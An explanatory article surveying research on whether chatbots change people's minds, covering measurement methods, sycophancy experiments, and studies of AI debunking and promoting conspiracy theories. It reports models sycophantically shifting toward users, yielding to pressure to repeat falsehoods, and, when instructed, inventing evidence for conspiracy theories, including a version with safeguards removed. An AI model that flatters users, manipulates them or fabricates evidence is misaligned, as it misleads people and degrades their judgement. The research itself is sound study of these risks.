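# Whether a chatbot can change a person's mind through argument

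## What it means for a chatbot to change someone's mind, and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the study of whether and how conversation with a computer program changes what people think. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to discuss a disputed question with a chatbot and ask for their opinion before and after. The questions have ranged from conspiracy theories to the best time of day to exercise. A program that argues well could persuade people to reject false rumours or to believe them. Some people also seek good counterarguments from chatbots to test their own thinking.

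People who say a chatbot changed their mind can mean different things. One person may have dropped a conviction, another may be slightly less sure of it, and a third may only have heard a better case for what they already thought. The instructions the chatbot was given also matter.

### The model and the side it argues

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. Before the conversation starts, whoever runs the chatbot can give the model written instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally do not see. The instructions may set a tone, rule out a topic, or tell the model which position to defend (its assigned side).

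A chatbot needs very little instruction to argue for an assigned side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models a stance to promote on one of 707 British political issues, and in one version the only added advice was to be as persuasive as possible. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the model was told to argue for the opposite of each participant's initial view, so someone who favoured morning exercise got the case for evening exercise, and vice versa. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others, though one model almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

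A model gives an unassigned answer when someone asks it a question without telling it which side to take. This answer can be very different from the argument the model makes when assigned a side. For example, a model that would say neither morning nor evening exercise is clearly better can still write a confident case for either. Most persuasion experiments test assigned sides, while a person at home usually gets unassigned answers, unless they ask the chatbot to argue against them, which assigns it a side. The unassigned answer can also vary with the user, because models tend to lean towards whatever view the user seems to hold. Researchers call this sycophancy.

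### Beliefs and attitudes

A belief is how likely a person thinks a factual claim is to be true. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) measured beliefs with a slider from 0 ("Definitely false") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely true"). An attitude is how much a person agrees with a statement of policy or value. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured attitudes to universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, by asking people how much they agreed with three statements, including that everyone should have a guaranteed income large enough to live on.

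When someone's belief changes, an outsider can often check whether the new belief is closer to the truth. A change in attitude can't be checked this way, since two well-informed people can disagree about basic income because they want different things. An outsider can still check the factual claims the chatbot made. In practice, changes in belief and attitude overlap. For example, a person may become less supportive of basic income after coming to believe that it costs more than they had thought.

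The literature does not consistently distinguish "belief" from related terms. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" for a person's support for a policy, how they would split money between two investment funds, and which of two food supplements they prefer. Only some of this is belief in the narrower sense.

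### An average shift and a count of reversals

Suppose a hundred people each rate their agreement with a statement at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, then talk with a chatbot that argues for it. If all of them move to 40, the average rises by 10 points, but everyone still disagrees, only less firmly. If instead twenty people move to 80 and the other eighty stay at 30, the average also rises to (20 × 80 + 80 × 30) / 100 = 40, but twenty people now agree with a statement they had rejected.

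A shift is a move of any size along the scale, and a reversal is a move from one side of the midpoint to the other. The average alone doesn't show how many people reversed, because that depends as much on where they started as on how far they moved. If the hundred people had all started at 45, the same uniform 10-point shift would have reversed all of them.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, illustrates a 10-point average shift, about the size found in the British political experiments, with a customer in a bar. In Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the customer arrives mildly opposed to beer, talks with the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine, so his opinion has shifted without reversing. This is a fair illustration if everyone moved about equally, but the average would be the same if most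 people did not move and a few changed sides.

Counts of reversals do not show how far people move. A person who goes from 49 to 51 counts, while one who goes from 95 to 55 does not, despite moving twenty times as far. People who start at exactly 50 have no side to leave, so Costello and colleagues left them out of their main count in *Just the Facts*. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a slider with six positions, from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, so everyone has to take a side. The drawback is that nobody can reverse by moving less than 20 points. Akbulut and colleagues keep a separate tally for people who already leaned the chatbot's way. Someone who goes from 40 to 75 after talking with a model that supports a policy has "flipped", while someone who goes from 40 to 15 after talking with a model that opposes it has had their view strengthened.

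Studies that use different scales often convert their results to standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations means the average moved by half of that spread. The choice of unit strongly affects how large a result sounds. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect of one openly persuasive conversation at 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they turned one of their questions into a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, the effect was 21 percentage points. They treated neutral answers as votes against, so a person who moved from neutral to mild support counted as a changed vote without having switched sides.

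### Four ways a mind can move

A change in rating from 30 to 40 is not enough to tell why the person moved. They may have weighed the chatbot's reasons and found some of them good. The chatbot may have deceived them with an invented statistic or a true but misleadingly presented one. They may have deferred, accepting the conclusion because of who or what stated it, without weighing the reasons. Or the chatbot may have flattered them for a view they already held, making them surer of it.

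The usual reference for sorting good influence from bad is El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They use "persuasion" as the broad term for influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist, which separates it from coercion. Within it they distinguish two forms:

- Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
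- Manipulation works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making.

Deception, on this account, is manipulation that creates false beliefs. Simon cites the same work but uses the words more narrowly. For Simon, persuasion means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation means bypassing that process by deceiving them. Simon's "persuasion" is therefore roughly El-Sayed and colleagues' "rational persuasion", a difference that is easy to miss when reading both texts.

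Weighing reasons and being deceived fall clearly on opposite sides of this line, but deference is harder to place. Relying on a knowledgeable source is often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. El-Sayed and colleagues object to fake expertise, which they classify as deception. They list flattery and sycophancy among the model features that build trust and rapport, and note that rapport can make people more receptive to both honest argument and manipulation.

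They also concede that the line is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same conversation, shames the client about their body. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the distinction as contentious among researchers. The distinction is also difficult to apply when a model is instructed to argue for one position, because it can make only true claims and still leave out facts that would have settled the matter the other way. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking as a mechanism of concern, yet the person being persuaded may be reasoning well from the information they have. They acknowledge that rational persuasion can also cause harm when someone's information is incomplete, as when good arguments convince a person to cook a child a nutritious meal and nobody has mentioned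 the child's allergy.

Researchers can partly separate these routes by changing one thing at a time, such as what people believe about the argument's source or whether the argument includes facts. The usual designs mostly don't test flattery, because the chatbot always argues against a person's first answer and so never agrees with it.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, follow the common pattern closely. Each person received one issue at random, rated three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box. Conspiracy studies begin a little differently. In *Just the Facts*, participants described a theory they found credible, a language model condensed it into one statement, and participants rated how likely it was to be true.

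The software then randomly assigns each person either to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to join a comparison group. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation is the likely cause.

Participants in the British experiments had to exchange at least two messages with the model and could exchange up to ten. They averaged seven messages over nine minutes, then answered the same questions again. When the model argues against each person's starting view, it pushes some people up the scale and others down, and these changes would cancel out in a plain average. *The persuasive power of large language models* therefore subtracts from 100 the scores of everyone who began on the upper side of the scale. A fall from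 80 to 60 becomes a rise from 20 to 40, so a higher score always means a view closer to the model's assigned side.

Studies use a comparison group because ratings can change without any argument. People who felt unusually sure of something on the first rating tend to give a more ordinary answer on the next, an effect known as regression to the mean. This is a particular risk in conspiracy studies, which admit only people whose belief is at or above the midpoint of the scale. To account for it, the control group chats with the same kind of model about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues used cats versus dogs, firefighters, and the American medical system; Velez and colleagues used impressions of autumn. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on average after the persuasive conversation and by 1.4 after the control, so about 13 points can be attributed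 to the argument. Opinions can also be very stable when nobody argues. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, the control group's ratings before and after correlated at 0.94, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their exact relative position.

Some comparison groups also receive persuasive material, which changes what a result means. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read cards that argued for one side. On public policy, 174 of the 553 people whose starting view the cards opposed (31%) reversed it. Among people who talked with a model that had a side to promote but no instruction to manipulate, 232 of 508 (46%) reversed their view. The 46% alone would overstate the conversation's effect, because a few cards could also have produced many of those reversals. The difference between the groups measures how much a chatbot adds to one-sided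 reading.

People who quit halfway can also bias the results. If people annoyed by the argument leave more often than those in a control group chatting about cats, the remaining groups are no longer alike. Hackenburg's and Costello's teams therefore both reran their analyses, counting dropouts as people whose views had not changed, and their main findings held.

Some teams ask their questions again later to see how much of the change remains. Hackenburg and colleagues did this after a month in one of their three studies. Without a follow-up, a rating taken seconds after the chat may reflect a lasting change of mind, a passing impression, or politeness towards the researchers. Nearly all of these measurements are self-reports. Akbulut and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign a petition or give up part of their bonus payment for a cause, so saying yes at least required something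 of them.

### What preregistration adds

Many of these teams preregister their experiments. Before collecting data, they file a dated document that states what they will measure, whom they will exclude and which comparisons they will make. An experiment of this size can produce dozens of results, split by topic, party, age or model. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one apparent effect even if the chatbot did nothing, and could write a paper about that one. With the filed plan, readers can check which result the team committed to in advance and whether the team later changed its methods. For example, Costello and colleagues recruited a second wave of participants after fewer people than expected named a conspiracy theory, and they report that they did so because an assumption in their plan had failed. Preregistration does not correct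 for a poor comparison group or a badly worded question.

The preregistered analysis in *Just the Facts* compared ratings on the full scale. The paper labels its count of people who crossed the midpoint as post hoc, meaning that the analysis was chosen after the fact. Velez and colleagues label their yes-or-no vote the same way. So in both papers, the figure closest to the everyday question of how many people changed their minds is the weaker evidence. This matters little for *Just the Facts*, because 23.1% of people crossed the midpoint after the persuasive conversation and 1.5% after the control, a gap too large to attribute to a convenient choice of analysis.

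## A writer who asked the same chatbot to argue the opposite

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, described spending four hours using a language model to improve the argument in a blog post he had drafted. By the end he found the post convincing and felt great about it. Then he asked the model to argue the opposite. Its response demolished his argument and convinced him that the opposite was true.

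Ruben, who writes a newsletter about using AI, retells the events in this order. According to gu-log, a blog that summarises Karpathy's posts, the same model did both jobs. AI Builders Brief (2026), a digest of posts by people in the industry, carried the story on 28 March and included the lesson Karpathy drew. He thought these models were useful for forming opinions because they can argue any side, provided that people test several angles and watch for the models' tendency to agree with them.

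Karpathy gave the model a side to argue both times. It first helped him strengthen his draft, then wrote the opposite case when he asked. The story doesn't mention him asking neutrally which side was right, so the model may never have given its own verdict, and may not have contradicted itself.

The four hours probably also made Karpathy easier to persuade. Each revision improved his own case, while he had yet to hear a good version of the opposing one. He may have changed his mind because the opposing case was stronger, or only because it was new to him. The retellings omit the post's argument, so we can't tell from them which happened.

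### Similar accounts

Ruben nearly had the same experience while writing about Karpathy's. Before publishing each newsletter, Ruben pastes the draft into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks it to argue against everything and point out the weakest claims. This draft recommended the same habit. Claude replied that the main thesis was shaky and that Karpathy's story counted against it. If a chatbot could win over a leading AI researcher so easily, Claude argued, testing ideas on one might be bad advice. About twenty minutes in, Ruben was close to rewriting the whole piece because of this reply, but then accepted some of the criticisms and rejected others. The published version advises people who feel that a chatbot has just proved them wrong to leave the conversation and ask themselves whether they really agree.

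Another user distrusted life satisfaction ratings, which ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 1 to 10, and said so to Claude. Claude defended the ratings, the user criticised the defence, and Claude conceded. But the criticism was obvious, and researchers in the field had presumably thought of a reply, so the user asked how a researcher who still defended the ratings would respond. The answer changed the user's mind on some points. When Claude conceded the next criticism too, the user asked for the defence again, and the new arguments resolved most of the remaining objections. If the user had stopped at the first concession, they would have kept their original view and thought Claude agreed with it.

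The most extreme case comes from a research study. A news feature on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in August 2026, opens with a woman whose rating went from 0 to 84.7 after she talked with a chatbot. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on the feature from the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, points out that she reported the rating herself immediately afterwards. The feature gives most weight to *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), though her result may not come from that study. That project alone collected 18,978 conversations. With so many to choose from, a journalist could find a very large shift even if most people moved only a little.

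These accounts can't show how common reversals are, because people rarely write about the conversations that didn't change their minds. They also end too early to show whether the change lasted. Karpathy, for example, may have returned to his first opinion the next morning. A person's report that an argument convinced them is no evidence about which conclusion was right, especially when the model would have argued for the opposite one if asked.

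### Why one model can do both

A language model learns from text in which people argue most sides of most disputes, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. Strengthening an essay and rebutting it are both ordinary writing tasks for the model, and it can write the rebuttal without first giving up a conviction, which a human editor might have to do.

Chatbots can also be sycophantic. Developers tune them partly on people's preferences, and people often prefer agreement, so a chatbot's answers can drift towards the user's view over a conversation.

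Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both this drift and the change in people's own opinions. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each person one of 50 disputed topics, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Everyone first rated their agreement. About a third then read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could look things up online. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. The researchers also gave the model personal details about half of these people, including their age, their job and their written reasons for their view. Afterwards, the participants rated their agreement again, and the researchers asked the model for its own rating in light of the conversation.

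| Group | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed statement | 0.75 | none |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The ratings run from 1 to 5. Debating moved people slightly more than reading did, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The model's ratings moved much further, usually from one end of the scale to near neutral. With the standard chatbot, the average gap between the person's rating and the model's shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7.

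Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted, which needs some qualification. Readers of the fixed statement also changed their ratings by three quarters of a point, so the result is really that conversation added little to reading. The averages ignore direction too, and a person who dug in counts the same as one who gave way. With about 80 people in each group, the estimate is loose enough that the standard chatbot could have added almost half a point. (The paper gives its final sample as 259, but the three groups add up to 249.)

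In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap narrowed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person moved. The two swapped positions in only 8 debates, and the person did most of the moving in 7 of those. Those 7, about 4% of all the debates, are the closest parallel in this experiment to what happened to Karpathy.

In one debate a participant defended compulsory community service in high schools by describing how the requirement had led to a love of volunteering. GPT-4o, which was supposed to oppose the idea, replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion. Participants noticed when the chatbot shifted toward their side but underestimated how much. Someone who argues with a chatbot until it agrees could easily take that as a sign that their argument was good.

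### The same rebuttal in two settings

Researchers can test whether a model yields to an argument or to the person making it by keeping the argument fixed and changing how it is presented. Kim and Khashabi (*Challenging the Evaluator*, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions on subjects including medicine, logic and common sense. They collected answers and reasoning from several models, then paired each answer from eight models with a conflicting answer from another model. The original answer was correct in roughly half of the pairs.

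In one setting, the model gave an answer and a user replied with a rebuttal that gave a conflicting answer and the reasoning for it. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate. On average, the eight models accepted the rebuttal 56.1% of the time when it came as a reply and 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. The gap was largest for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted it 86.0% of the time as a reply and 56.5% in the comparison. GPT-4o mini was the exception and accepted the rebuttal more often in the comparison.

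Reasons mattered less than might be expected. When the reply only stated that the answer should be a particular letter, models switched to that letter 84.5% of the time. When the reply formally asked them to assess the same letter, again without giving reasons, they switched 24.1% of the time. This may be because a flat correction sounds as if it comes from someone who has the answer key. The exact percentages probably don't apply to conversations today, because real users phrase things in many more ways and the experiment used models from 2024 and 2025.

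Kim and Khashabi found that models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones in every setting. Even the flat correction overturned 93% of wrong answers and 76% of right ones, a gap of 17 points. The gap grew to 25 points in the side-by-side comparison, so models were better at telling good rebuttals from bad ones when no user seemed to be pressing them. These results are less extreme than the conclusion some commentators draw from Karpathy's story, that models have no positions at all. gentic.news' *LLMs Don't Hold Positions*, for example, argues that models only mirror the user's argument. To correct a model, Kim and Khashabi suggest opening a new session and presenting the disagreement as something to evaluate. Karpathy could have done this with his two essays. Experiments in which people hear both sides test a related remedy.

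### What one-sided arguments do to a model's answer

Four hours of work on one side of a question also fills a conversation with arguments for that side. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested whether such arguments change a model's answers. He wrote 30 contentious questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side. Five models answered every question 50 times with the arguments and 50 times without, and he took the majority answer.

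The arguments often changed the models' answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered yes to 4 of the 30 questions without them and to 18 when they were listed in a paragraph above the question. Llama 3.3 70B went from agreeing with 1 of the 30 viewpoints to agreeing with 14. For some other combinations of model and wording, the answers changed as much or more, while for others they hardly changed. When a question presented the view as a statement and asked for a yes or no, the models almost always avoided taking a side. Across all the settings, most of the answers that were initially neutral or opposed stayed that way.

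Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones from other questions. The models agreed less often, and he concludes that the content of the arguments, not sycophancy, changed their answers. The result does rule out the idea that any list of confident sentences would have the same effect. But it doesn't fully rule out sycophancy, because a model can infer from relevant arguments for one side what the person asking probably thinks, and it can't do that from arguments about an unrelated topic.

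Asking a chatbot whether a draft is right at the end of a long one-sided session is a poor test of the draft. If Karpathy had asked about his post after four hours, the model would have answered with hours of arguments for his side in its context.

### Disagreement from newer models

Developers have worked on sycophancy since these experiments. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, which used an automatic classifier to detect it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude would push back and whether it kept its position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates may be higher partly because a user's view on either subject is hard to prove wrong.

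Repeated pressure is a harder test than a single request for advice. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports on research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which enough pushing could get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. The models typically refused at first but gave in after a few turns. According to the university, AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

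A model that disagrees more often does not necessarily give better feedback. The blogger Sean Goedecke suspects that newer models more subtly flatter people who dislike open praise. They raise an objection that the user can easily answer by clarifying the idea, and the user feels clever. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains of nearly the opposite. In his experience, models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add small corrections, even when a plain yes would be accurate. Both are personal impressions, unsupported by counts. If either is right, though, a chatbot's objections can come from habit as easily as its agreement can, and a user who assumes every objection identifies a real flaw will sometimes change a draft that was fine.

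### How agreement moves from turn to turn

Most persuasion experiments collect ratings from participants only before and after the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected a rating after every message from the chatbot. They analyzed 255 completed conversations in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, argued against an American participant's starting view.

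For 106 of the participants, the topic was a real decision of their own. Each described the decision, and another model turned it into a statement they could agree or disagree with, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." This is closer to how people use chatbots at home than a debate on a random political issue. These participants also already knew a good deal about the subject, and the chatbot lacked much of that information.

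GPT-5 still shifted people's ratings on these personal questions more than control conversations did. The same was true for standard debate topics and for voice conversations. The control group appears to have had only nine people, based on the reported group sizes, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

The researchers then sorted 84 of the conversations into two groups by the path the ratings took. In 44 of them, the person ended only about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other 40, the shift was about 44 points. The average across all 84 is about 23 points, which describes neither group well. But the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, so the result does not prove that there are two kinds of people. The same person might change little on one topic and a lot on another.

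On the standard topics, people's ratings shifted less when the chatbot relied more on authority, for instance by citing what a doctor had said. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier experiment by another team. Emotional appeals were more common in the conversations with large shifts. These styles may not have caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random and GPT-5 may have written differently to people who were already changing their minds.

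Those whose views shifted a lot did most of their shifting early, then drifted partway back before the conversation ended. Jiang and colleagues also found that changes of stance became rarer as their debates went on. A strong first counterargument may therefore shift some people's views more at first than it does once they have had time to answer it. Karpathy's story ends with that first counterargument, before any drift back would have started.

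## Conspiracy theories argued down and argued up

Accounts like Karpathy's end soon after the new argument, and often nobody can check which side was right. Conspiracy theories allow a better test, because most are false and researchers can question the same people again weeks later. This line of research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*.

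Many psychologists had argued that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as a wish for certainty or control. If so, counterevidence should do little to change their minds. Costello and his co-authors suspected that earlier counterevidence had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same one for different reasons. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons.

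### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment followed the usual pattern for conspiracy studies, except that the American participants also wrote down the evidence that had led them to their theory. The analysis covered 774 people who rated their theory at least 50 out of 100. About 60% of them then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had their written reasons and was told to talk them out of the belief. The rest had a control conversation. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

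Belief fell by 16.8 points more after the persuasive conversation than after the control. In the persuasive group, 27.4% of people ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Despite the large average fall, nearly three quarters of the persuasive group did not come to doubt their theory. The fall was 12.3 points in a second experiment, which had slightly different questions and about twice as many people, and 11.0 points in a third, which used survey respondents who tend to pay less attention.

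The team questioned the first group again after ten days and after two months. Average belief had barely changed since the end of the conversation. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their original belief, the fall would still have been 12.7 points. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, saw some people drift partway back within a single conversation. The difference may arise because their topics were mostly policies and personal decisions, where people can rely on their own values after hearing a new argument, but nobody has tested this explanation.

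The conversation had less effect on people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. Their belief fell by about 6 points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 11. Belief in fifteen other popular theories, which the chatbot had mostly not discussed, fell by about 3 points.

Costello and colleagues also hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 of the model's claims, drawn from sample conversations about the main kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading. People were therefore changing their minds mostly in response to true statements from a model arguing for the correct view. In 1.2% of cases the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Belief in these did not measurably fall, but so few people named one that the estimate ranges from a fall of 39 points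 to a rise of 52. The paper left open whether a model could argue equally well for a falsehood.

### Errors in the data, and a correction

*Science* had attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper by 13 June 2026, when Sina covered the story in *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026). Journals use these notices to warn readers about a problem they are still examining. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults that made some of the published numbers difficult to reproduce. The paper and the analysis code used different rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset.

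On 29 September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The sample shrank from 2,190 to 2,094 people, of whom 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. In the corrected data, belief still fell by about 20% of its initial level, and the drop still lasted two months. The more specific figures above, including the 16.8 points and the 27.4%, come from the original analysis, so the corrected values may differ somewhat.

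The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). An independent replication is better support than a reanalysis by the original team because it does not depend on the faulty dataset, so the main finding seems safe.

### Why the arguments worked

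The 2024 conversations combined evidence with friendliness, close attention to the person's own reasons and whatever authority people grant to an AI. Later experiments changed these features one at a time. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Rand told Nieman Lab about a follow-up in which the model was told to skip the politeness and just present the facts. It worked just as well, though Rand guessed that outright rudeness would have made it less effective.

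Adapting the argument to a person's values doesn't seem to help much either. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Some talked with a model that tailored information to their claim, others with one that also appealed to their values. Both versions lowered belief more than a control conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Belief dropped most among the strongest believers, though they also had the most room to fall.

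Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, conclude from the earlier experiments that relevant facts and evidence are key to changing people's minds. But participants had no time to check most of what they read, so they were responding to statements that looked like facts. Because nearly all of those statements were true, the experiments couldn't separate the effect of being true from the effect of sounding factual.

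In the 2024 study, people who put more trust in AI and in public institutions also changed their beliefs more. A statistic gives people little reason to change their minds if they distrust its source. So even in conversations that consist mostly of evidence, people are probably partly deferring to the source as well as weighing the evidence.

### Other trials, and people who came by choice

Velez and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from the AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review of randomised trials. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The first 2024 experiment reported a larger drop of 16.8 points, or 1.15 standard deviations, but part of this gap may come from measuring the effect in standard deviations. That experiment admitted only people who already believed their theory, so their ratings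 were close together. In a sample with more varied ratings, the same 16.8-point drop would equal fewer standard deviations.

Nearly everyone in these trials was paid to take part. The 2024 team also opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could discuss a theory, and it drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that among visitors who finished and shared their data, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change, and 17% ended more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before the conversation and 100 after it.

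Unlike typical believers, these visitors were highly educated and mostly Democrats, and some were probably testing the bot or joking. The site had no control group, so some of the 17% who became more certain may just have moved the slider a little differently the second time.

Dollman also tried the bot himself on the theory that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory. He found it long-winded and too ready to follow his lead. It gave its best argument only when he asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against the theory.

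### Theories about events still unfolding

A chatbot arguing about the moon landing can use decades of published rebuttals, but few exist in the first days after a shocking event. Costello, Rabb and their colleagues ran one experiment in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held a conspiratorial view of the event. About half talked with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds, a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

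Compared with the cats-and-dogs group, belief fell by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. The list of facts lowered it by only about one point. In the debates studied by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, conversation added little to reading a fixed statement of the opposing view. But those readers were given an argument and could look things up online, while people given the list had to work out for themselves what the facts implied.

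More people quit the debunking conversations than the comparison tasks. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the conversation about the assassination attempt, 3 left the one about pets and nobody left the fact list. The researchers counted people who left as if they had not changed their minds. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, the debunking conversations keep their advantage over the pet conversation for people's own theories, but their advantage over the fact list in the Trump experiment becomes uncertain.

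The researchers also had a language model classify the chatbot's sentences by the kind of argument they made. Almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives when Trump was shot, and in conversations about that shooting the chatbot relied less on facts and reasoning than it did with older theories. It said more about how much remained unknown and which sources to trust, and it asked more questions that made people examine their own evidence. More was known about Kirk's killer, and those conversations looked much like the ones about older theories. The experiment did not test which kind of argument persuaded people.

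Even when a chatbot has little evidence against a belief, it can weaken the belief by pointing out that there is little evidence for it. This is sensible advice about a rumour, but it would sound just as sensible in the first week of a real conspiracy, before the evidence came out. People who become less sure at that stage are being more careful, but they are not necessarily closer to the truth. In the Trump experiment, trust in the official explanation did not rise.

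In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because it was trained on text written before his death. Leaving these conversations out barely changed the immediate results.

The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. Among the 270 believers who returned for a survey about the second incident, those who had gone through the earlier debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a shooting at a Michigan church and found no difference between the groups.

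### The same model on the other side

If sounding factual is enough, a model should be able to raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. They asked people to name a theory they were unsure about and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75, so that belief could move either way. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side.

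The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers' colleagues had retrained to remove its safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points and rose by 11.9. OpenAI's safeguards rarely stopped the ordinary model from trying to promote the theory, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

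People also thought well of the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5) and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after those with the misleading chatbot. People may have rated it highly because it seemed to agree with a theory they half believed, or because its arguments were new to them. Novelty may also have helped the rebuttal that won over Karpathy. However, one analysis that pools all four experiments reports better ratings for debunking, which contradicts the separate results and the paper's discussion. The evidence that the misleading chatbot persuaded people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they preferred it.

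The averages also don't show how far individual people moved. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Bunking more often produced small shifts, as if people had decided there might be something in the theory, while debunking more often led someone to drop it almost entirely. The authors made this comparison after seeing the data, but found the same pattern in the fourth experiment, with other models.

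### Undoing the false belief

Everyone in the bunking group got a correction before leaving. They first read that the chatbot had probably given them false information. Then, in a new conversation, a model with access to the full transcript rebutted the earlier false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the bunking conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

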